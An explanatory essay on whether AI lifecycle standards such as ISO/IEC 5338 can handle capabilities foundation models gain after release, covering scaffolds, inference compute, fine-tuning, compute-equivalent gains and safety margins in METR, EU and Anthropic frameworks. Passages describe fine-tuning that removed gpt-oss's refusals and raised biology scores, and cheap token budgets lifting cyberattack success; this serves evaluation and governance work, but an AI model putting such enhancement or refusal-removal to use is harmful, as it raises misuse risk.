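# Can AI lifecycle standards cope with capabilities that appear after deployment?

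## What are lifecycle standards, and what do they ask for after release?

A lifecycle standard sets out the processes an organisation should follow from an AI system's design to its retirement. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), known in the field as 5338. It extends older standards for software and engineering, and much of its guidance on the period after release deals with models that become less accurate as the world changes. Foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also become more capable after release. Whether lifecycle standards can cope with that matters to the companies that follow them and the regulators who may cite them.

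### Standards for how people work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish these documents jointly. Their subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, drafts them. It consists of delegates from national standards bodies, and other international organisations also take part. The national bodies comment and vote on drafts, and can then issue the finished text as their own standard. Danish Standards issued ISO/IEC 5338 unchanged in January 2024.

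Following a lifecycle standard is normally voluntary, but it can become binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it. In ISO's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

A process standard describes work, so an auditor checks whether the organisation did the work and kept the records. A product test, such as an electrical safety test for a toaster, passes or fails the product itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) similarly separates product certification, which concerns the AI system, from management system certification, which concerns the organisation that uses it.

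To conform to 5338, an organisation must carry out every process, activity and task in the document. It may skip one that has no bearing on its system, but must justify and document the omission. The organisation decides how accurate its model must be, either alone or in agreement with a customer. Rob van der Veer works at Software Improvement Group, a consultancy directly involved in the standard. In *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* (2024), he describes the standard's main use as structuring engineering work, rather than serving as a certification scheme in its own right.

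### The stages of a system's life

The stages come from a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), or 22989 for short. It defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system "from conception through retirement" and names eight stages:

1. Inception: the organisation weighs needs, requirements and risks, and decides whether to build an AI system at all.
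2. Design and development: engineers gather data and build the system.
3. Verification and validation: they test it.
4. Deployment: they put it where people will use it.
5. Operation and monitoring: staff run the system and watch how it performs.
6. Continuous validation: they go on testing it while it is in use.
7. Re-evaluation: the organisation looks again at the system in the light of results, and may send it back for more development.
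8. Retirement: the organisation takes the system out of use.

Under 22989, retirement includes replacing a model with a more advanced version, as well as switching a system off. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), which proposes a lifecycle template for high-risk AI, notes this but counts such a replacement as maintenance. The boundary between updating a system and retiring it therefore depends partly on convention.

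ISO/IEC 5338 does not prescribe a particular life cycle, and the stages can overlap or repeat. Development and operation can happen at the same time, a system that fails a test can return to design, and re-evaluation can lead to many rounds of redevelopment and redeployment to fix bugs or make updates. Different organisations can own different stages, with one supplying data, another the model and a third the software around it.

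### How 5338 builds on older standards

A stage is a period in a system's life, while a process is a kind of work that can recur in several stages. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 already described such processes for engineered systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 described them for software. ISO/IEC 5338 keeps the structure of these two standards and sorts the processes into three types.

5338 contains 33 processes, ranging from buying and selling systems to disposing of them. Its generic processes, such as managing infrastructure, carry over unchanged from the older standards. Its modified processes keep their older purpose but add, remove or alter elements for AI. Three AI-specific processes have no direct predecessor: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Van der Veer explains that training a model has no process of its own because it fits within the existing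 implementation process.

For many of the modified processes, the text makes the tasks in the older standards mandatory, states that AI brings no additional tasks, and then lists "AI-specific particularities" that organisations should consider. One reviewer objected to this in comments that BIS collected on the identical Indian version. The reviewer counted 19 places that needed revisiting and argued that the listed points were activities and tasks in their own right.

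The committee also explained that AI needed separate treatment because machine-learning systems depend on data, give probabilistic answers and behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. The first difference it lists is "measurable potential decay", and much of the work after release follows from it. A deployed model can lose accuracy through drift, and ISO/IEC 5338 distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the incoming data come to differ from the training data. In concept drift, the right answer for the same kind of input changes. An organisation can measure both by comparing the model's inputs and outputs with what it expected.

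### After release, process by process

Before release, engineers *verify* a model, which means checking it against its specification. The later processes appear below in roughly the order they apply, although several run throughout.

Transition moves the system into its working environment. For a machine-learning model, this is the step that deploys it.

Validation, unlike verification, checks whether a system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. A model can meet its entire specification and still fail validation if the specification left out something that turns out to matter.

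Continuous validation repeats the test after deployment. A diagram in the 2022 vocabulary standard showed this stage as applying to *continuous learning*, where a system keeps training while in operation. ISO/IEC 5338 removed that condition and made the stage available to fixed models too, because a model whose internal settings never change can still suffer from data drift, concept drift or a technical fault. According to the purpose clause, which BIS reproduces in its table of comments, the behaviour people want from a model can change. When the deviations are substantial, the remedy is retraining or continuous learning, as part of maintenance. The Indian reviewer wanted to add rebuilding the model as a remedy.

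A separate process covers the measurements behind this work. For systems that affect safety, organisations "shall" consider AI-specific measures such as the probability of a wrong output; for other systems, considering these measures is recommended. The clause distinguishes drift caused by a changing environment from drift caused by the system's own autonomous changes.

Operation is the day-to-day running of the system. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), which describes AI operations in general, lists scheduled processing jobs, error monitoring and responses to failures. Under 5338, a company that supplies a system to another should consider using the contract negotiations to agree on monitoring, on intervention if performance varies with the incoming data, and on improvements if the system falls short of the required performance.

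Maintenance keeps the system fit for its job, and for machine learning it includes retraining and tuning. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* describes a practice in which developers who add or change a function repeat the steps from planning to testing, to an extent that depends on the scale of the change. Such changes are frequent because developers assume from the start that shifting data will reduce a model's accuracy.

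Configuration management means recording which version of each part of a system is in use and controlling who changes it. In ordinary software those parts are mostly code. An AI system also includes its model, its datasets and the scripts that prepare the data, and a team that has lost track of any of these will struggle to explain why the system has started to behave differently.

Risk management, which runs from inception onwards, means identifying risks, judging their size, deciding what to do about them and monitoring them. For details, 5338 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, a separate standard on AI risk. Van der Veer mentions transparency, unwanted bias and purpose-binding (using data only for the purpose it was collected for) as topics that AI adds. Systems that could do more harm should get more attention.

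Disposal ends the system's life. The organisation deals with the data and programs it has kept, and tells users what they need to know.

### A fraud model that drifts

Fraud detection, one of the applications named in the introduction to 5338, shows how the processes connect. An imaginary bank trains a model on a year of card payments and requires it to catch at least 80% of fraudulent payments while wrongly stopping no more than 1 legitimate payment in 500. Before release, the bank tests the model on past payments not used to train it. The model catches 850 of 1,000 frauds and stays within the limit on false alarms. The bank deploys it, confirms that the fraud team can work with its alerts, and starts continuous validation.

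Six months later, customers have increased their use of instant transfers from 5% to 20% of payments. This is data drift, and the monitoring team sees it at once because detecting it requires only the incoming payments. Criminals have also begun testing stolen cards with small purchases at online shops. Such purchases used to be harmless but are now often a warning sign, which is concept drift. The team takes longer to find this change because it learns which payments were fraudulent only when customers complain, sometimes weeks later. Once those complaints arrive, the team calculates that the model now catches 62% of frauds, well below the required 80%.

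The shortfall triggers maintenance. Data engineers assemble recent payments with confirmed labels, and the team retrains the model on them. The introduction to 5338 describes this same need for new training data "more representative of current production data". The team then verifies the new version on recent payments kept out of the training set, and checks that the model still recognises the older kinds of fraud. The new version catches 840 in 1,000 fraudulent payments. The bank records the new version, its training data and its alert threshold under configuration management, reviews the risks, deploys the model and validates it again in use. Monitoring resumes with the new version as the baseline.

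The model's job stayed the same throughout the episode. The bank knew before release what the model was for, which errors mattered and what score would count as failure, so the monitoring team could always compare the results with those criteria.

### Two frameworks around the lifecycle

ISO/IEC 42001, also from December 2023, is a management system standard. It covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work, whereas 5338 covers the engineering. Independent certifiers audit organisations against 42001. One of its controls covers the period after deployment. According to the summary in Aviso Consultancy's *AI system operation and monitoring*, the organisation defines and documents what a system needs for ongoing operation, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The standard's main clauses also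 require the organisation to repeat its AI risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Internal audits and management reviews then check whether these arrangements work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means setting out a system's context and possible harms. *AI lifecycle*, a guide from the testing and certification company Nemko, notes that organisations may perform the functions in any order across the lifecycle. After deployment, an organisation using the framework monitors how the system behaves and tracks risks that nobody anticipated. It also has a plan for gathering user feedback, letting people appeal against or override decisions, responding to incidents and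 managing changes. Someone must have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system whose results no longer match its intended use.

### Revisions under way

The British Standards Institution's catalogue listed ISO/IEC 5338 as current in September 2026, still in its first edition. In July 2026 the same catalogue listed the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, as current but under review. National bodies voted between August and November 2025 on a draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025), which adds entries for terms such as foundation model, large language model and prompt. A standards catalogue lists 17 March 2027 as the publication date for the amendment's European version. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025. The machine-learning framework that 5338 also draws on has its own draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's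 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025).

The new definitions in 22989 probably will not carry over to 5338 automatically, because 5338's list of required references cites the 2022 edition, and only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. But the list cites the machine-learning framework without a date, so the latest edition applies, including any amendments.

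### Terms for foundation models

The draft amendment defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. A few more terms describe how developers and users work with such models.

- A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks; EU law uses the near-equivalent "general-purpose AI model".
- Post-training is training after the main training run, to make a model more useful, capable or safe.
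- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, by its developer or by someone else.
- A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or check its work.
- Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training.
- Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning.
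- An affordance is something that people give a model the means to do, such as browsing the web or running code.

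## How does a model gain capabilities after release, and how large are the gains?

A foundation model can get better after release at tasks that nobody thought to test. The bank's fraud model, by contrast, could only lose accuracy until someone retrained it, and the bank knew which score to watch. Sometimes a foundation model improves because the developer or another company has altered its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Often the weights are unchanged, and the improvement comes from the software around the model, extra computation, or a tester who has found a better way to use it.

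### Six routes to later capability

| Route | Do the weights change? | Who makes the change? | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Yes | The developer | Yes |
| New tools | Not necessarily | The developer, a company building on the model, or a user | Partly, if the model runs on the developer's service |
| New scaffold | No | The developer, a company building on the model, or a user | It sees the requests, but not the software that sends them |
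| More inference compute | No | Whoever sets the limit and pays | Yes, on its own service |
| Fine-tuning by others | Yes | Another company, a researcher or a user | Only if it hosts the fine-tuning |
| Better elicitation | Not in the released model | Anyone who tests the model | Only its own tests, and those that others report |

How much a developer can see of its model's use depends mostly on where the model runs. If customers use the developer's own service, every request and answer passes through its servers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that developers could analyse this traffic and stop risky enhancements. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the traffic never reaches the developer.

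In further post-training, the developer continues to train a released model, on worked examples or by rewarding it for correct solutions, and issues the result as an update, which may keep the same name. In 2026 Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

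A new tool gives a model a new way to act. The software around the model describes the tool in the text that the model reads, and the model writes a request in an agreed format. The software then carries out the request and adds the result to the text. Early models often needed fine-tuning before they could use a tool this way, but a model already trained to write such requests needs only the tool's description.

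A scaffold calls the same model many times and controls what the model reads at each step. ReAct, one of the simplest, has the model take an action, read the result and repeat. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe. Before each action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that repeated calls can help a fixed model by giving it a chance to correct errors and perhaps by increasing its effective capacity.

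With more inference compute, a model can reason for longer, take a longer series of actions, or make more attempts from which the best is chosen. Testers usually measure this compute in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Other companies can also fine-tune a model, and may take on legal duties by doing so. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing coding tasks well.

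Better elicitation doesn't change the released model, because testers do any fine-tuning on a private copy. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capabilities a test found in a model and those that better elicitation reveals.

### New, undiscovered or easier to reach

A capability is new if no prompt, scaffold or budget would have elicited it from the released system. It was undiscovered if the released system could already do the task but the tests missed it. In other cases, people already knew about the capability, and more of them become able to use it.

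AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives an example of an undiscovered capability. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Anyone willing to pay for those tokens could have had the same result on release day. A better scaffold can instead widen access to a capability. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models and found cases in which a change of scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Removing a model's refusals also widens access, since the model already had the capability.

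Capabilities gained through tools are harder to classify because they can be new to the system even though the model is unchanged. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, to laboratory equipment and synthesised several substances. A model that produces only text cannot carry out a synthesis by itself. ISO/IEC 5338 covers AI systems, so connecting the equipment would count as a change under the standard even though the model file is identical.

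In training, the line between drawing out an existing capability and adding a new one is disputed. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the model already acquired in its main training run. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although its developers left most of the main training unchanged. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

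One way to test whether further training added a capability is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it occasionally succeeds, the training may only have made success more frequent. Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts. It concluded that the model could now reach more correct solutions, not just reach the same ones more consistently. This is some evidence of new capability, although the earlier model might have found the same solutions with more attempts.

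### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a coding test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore introduced the *compute-equivalent gain*: how many times more training compute would give the same improvement as a given enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Test a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the enhancement.
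2. Test a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose that scores on a test rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A model scores 50, and a new scaffold lifts it to 55. Those 5 points are half of what a tenfold increase would bring. On a logarithmic scale, half a tenfold increase means multiplying by the square root of 10, so the scaffold is worth about 3.2 times the compute. The general formula is:

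compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

The answer depends heavily on how many points tenfold compute adds. If it added only 2 points on this test, the same scaffold would be equivalent to 10^2.5, or about 316, times the training compute. A very large figure can therefore mean that the enhancement is excellent or that extra training barely raises scores on that test.

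Davidson and colleagues took results from published papers and ran no experiments themselves. They sorted the enhancements into five types, with one example of each shown here.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
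| Prompting | Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS: a search through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

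Many of these figures are lower bounds, because researchers rarely tested enough models for a precise estimate. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

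Where data allowed, the team used the logarithmic formula. In one paper, training the model that picks the best answer on human judgements of each reasoning step added 8 points on a maths test. Using 200 times the compute had added 20 points on the same test, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8. For fine-tuning combined with majority voting, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test, which the team considered implausible.

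Most of the enhancements gave a gain above 5, and some gave more than 20. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, describes gains worth 5 to 20 times the compute "at less than 1% the cost". That cost covers only the computation for fine-tuning, not staff time or the higher price of each answer. The higher price matters little to someone who needs one dangerous answer, but a great deal to a company serving millions of customers.

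The estimates have other weaknesses. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had received too little training data for their size, which made the enhancements look stronger. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from chain of thought when they recalculated it with more recent models. The measure also doesn't work for many agents, because no amount of training would let a model without tools browse the web or run code. The team suspected that gains shrink when people combine several enhancements for the same task, but had too little data to check. They thought the individual figures were noisy but trusted them more as a group, as evidence that cheap changes can match a tenfold or hundredfold increase in training compute. They therefore recommended a safety margin when developers decide whether to release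 a model.

Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a gain of roughly 10 on maths and science tests, within a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from longer thinking. Roughly 10% of the tests Epoch AI reviewed showed essentially no improvement. The estimate depends on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built from.

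Epoch AI thought this training had added less than 20% to the compute. Some developers have since expanded their post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The figure of under 1% is for techniques from 2020 to 2023, and a developer's update today may take far more compute.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

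In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, published a direct comparison between a developer's post-training and an outsider's elicitation. The comparison used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing servers, building simple web services, solving programming puzzles and answering research questions. METR had not used these tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

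METR first compared three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold: the model after its main training run, OpenAI's March 2023 release, and the June 2023 update. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. The first used OpenAI's format for messages and tool requests. The second added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images. In the third, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. METR also ran the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, in all four scaffolds.

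OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, or by 26 percentage points before rounding, according to METR. METR's best agent gained about as much when it moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work raised the rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

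METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much capability to a model that has already been competently trained as an agent. The 26-point gain does not measure growth after release, however, because OpenAI had done part of this post-training before the public first saw GPT-4. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the starting figure of 5% was probably too low.

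Other limitations mean the study may understate the possible gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training, and it left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where a developer may have done less training and an outsider may find easier gains. METR expected that considerable improvement was still possible.

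### Further training by outsiders

Unlike METR, OpenAI had the weights and its own training software. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it used them to test how far an attacker might raise the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

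Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's scores on many of the biology tests. Part of the gain came from greater capability and part from the model no longer refusing to answer. Overall, the model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be under its threshold for high risk. Giving the fine-tuned model more attempts and taking the most common answer did not improve its biology results further.

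Wallace and colleagues expected improvements in particular areas but no dramatic change in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. That fits METR's tentative conclusion. But the result applies to one model and to the training methods of 2025, and OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. OpenAI can do little about later improvements because it cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests of an open-weight model should include a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify it.

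### Scaffolds and tools on recent models

The 2025 and 2026 evidence on scaffolds is inconsistent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 28 points higher than the worst on the harder questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The scaffold with the lowest score also had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap.

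*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, found a similar spread. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and on 69.8% in Codex, which OpenAI built for its models. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 varied by less than 1 point across the four scaffolds tested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites coding tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general one. For tools alone, it gives the example of an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its builders cut the number of tools from 15 to 2.

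METR found no such effect when it compared its simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with the leading commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. It measured the length of software task that a model can complete, and repeatedly resampled the results to check for chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. METR noted that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively, while its tests allow no human help.

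These results are easier to reconcile because the comparisons measure different things. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds includes performance lost to a bad scaffold, such as one designed for a competitor's model. Capability growth after release depends on how much a future scaffold can outperform the one the developer tested with. METR came closer to measuring this, and found a gain of about zero for two models on one set of tasks.

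Some evidence suggests that gains from scaffolds are shrinking. On a well-known coding test, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the strongest model's performance in a minimal scaffold and in the best scaffold built by outsiders. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the gap had begun to narrow in more recent results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%.

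Part of this narrowing may come from the test itself, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less left to gain. AISI also mentioned the time outsiders need to build scaffolds for a new model. Models may also learn to do without scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* describes an experiment with small models on puzzles, in which a large enough model learned to match and then exceed a smaller one working inside a scaffold.

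Among the Anthropic models Starace tested, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before collecting any data, that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), however, cites another study that found weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold. A developer therefore cannot assume that the elicitation gap will close as its models improve.

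Scaffolds have a more consistent effect on the resources a model uses. Across 642 coding tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Yet one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. Together with the hundredfold savings that Gundlach and colleagues found, these results suggest that a new scaffold will often reduce the resources needed for a known capability without adding a new one.

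### More computation for the same model

METR's 2024 agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. AISI says that a larger token budget rarely changed results until late 2025, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

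McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to other subjects. They kept the scaffold constant, let six models submit answers repeatedly, and measured how much the models gained beyond the budget testers typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
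| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains varied widely between models on the two tests with large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains were small because testers already give models large budgets for that work, which left less room for improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a rise of about 25% on the two computing tests when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The HealthBench gains were small because all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

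According to AISI, extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. Most users cannot supply that feedback for an exam question, but in a cyberattack the target system often does.

Newer models generally gain more from a larger token budget. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in the set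 would take an expert 12 hours.

Falling token prices also make these gains available to more people. With the same weights, tools and scaffold, many more users can afford an amount of computation that only a government or a large company would have paid for on release day.

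## Can testing before release allow for later gains?

The main alternative to reassessing a model after release is to test it thoroughly once beforehand and release it only if its measured capability is well below the level judged dangerous. This gap, the *safety margin*, leaves room for later gains. If it could cover every gain over the model's life, a lifecycle standard would hardly need a reassessment trigger for growing capability.

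### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that fails a task in a test might have completed it with a different prompt, set of tools or budget, as with the cyber tasks that models in AISI's tests solved only with a larger token budget. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't state how they were elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the elicitation procedure and the assumptions that link test behaviour to real risk.

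A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound on its capabilities, to know whether anyone could do something dangerous with it. More elicitation raises the lower bound, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that there will always be another way to improve a score. Its target is the capability that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of enhancement. If a developer releases a model widely without much elicitation, someone may later discover a technique that shows the safeguards were too weak from the start.

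### How a margin works in METR's protocol

METR (2024) published an example protocol for models that might carry out harmful tasks on their own. Testers improve the model's prompts, tools and training on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. The tasks fall into seven levels according to how long a person would need. The lowest level covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, each further level covers tasks four times as long, and the highest ends at 256 hours. The testers add up the success rates for all the levels and convert the sum into a task length, or horizon:

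horizon in hours = 4^(sum of success rates) ÷ 60

In one of METR's examples, a model completes all the tasks at the lowest level, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four, and none at the top two. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

The developer then raises this figure to allow for what may happen after the test, such as more training or some months of elicitation, and compares the result with a danger threshold. If the threshold is 4 hours and the developer expects later elicitation to add half a level, the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours and the model passes. If the developer expects a full level, the horizon quadruples to 6.8 hours and the model fails. The test results are the same in both cases, so whether the model passes depends entirely on the adjustment.

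METR did not recommend a size for the adjustment. It pointed to its GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates and did not yet feel it could defend a general set of thresholds. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound: a model with a horizon below 1 hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale.

The protocol treats random error separately. A developer that wants to be 95% confident of staying below a threshold repeats the tests until the confidence interval lies below that threshold, or else treats the model as above it. Repetition can't correct for a missing technique, because every run omits that technique.

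In guidelines that accompany the protocol, METR (2024) suggested a way to allow for easy gains without achieving them all. Testers read through the failed runs and sort the failures. Some are "spurious", such as a refusal or a software bug that cuts off the instructions. An outsider could fix these quickly, so the testers either fix them or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious remedy, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The testers try to fix these on the practice tasks, but don't correct any that remain in the final test.

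At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. METR wanted another team to try to beat the score and someone to compare the projection with the model's later performance. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

### Margins in the EU code and Anthropic's policy

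The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes a safety margin part of the release decision. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must normally define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. Measure 4.1 then requires a safety margin when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It must also allow for errors in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and for people getting around the safeguards.

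The code gives no figure or formula for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate for the risk. Under Measure 7.2, the company explains its margin to the EU's AI Office, together with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Officials can therefore question a margin but have no number to check it against. The most practical guidance is in Measure 4.1, which refers to the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose last model gained 10 points after testing has good reason to allow at least 10 points for the next one.

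The code also requires testers to be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. Testers must give the model tools and scaffolds at least equal to those they expect it to have in use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took a similar approach in version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or much custom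 infrastructure.

A footnote added a safety margin in case, in the months after testing, a customer modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or someone stole the model and improved it. According to the same footnote, estimating these effects "is very difficult given the state of research today".

This headroom covered only some months of the model's life, and the policy left out surprising advances, where a margin would be most useful.

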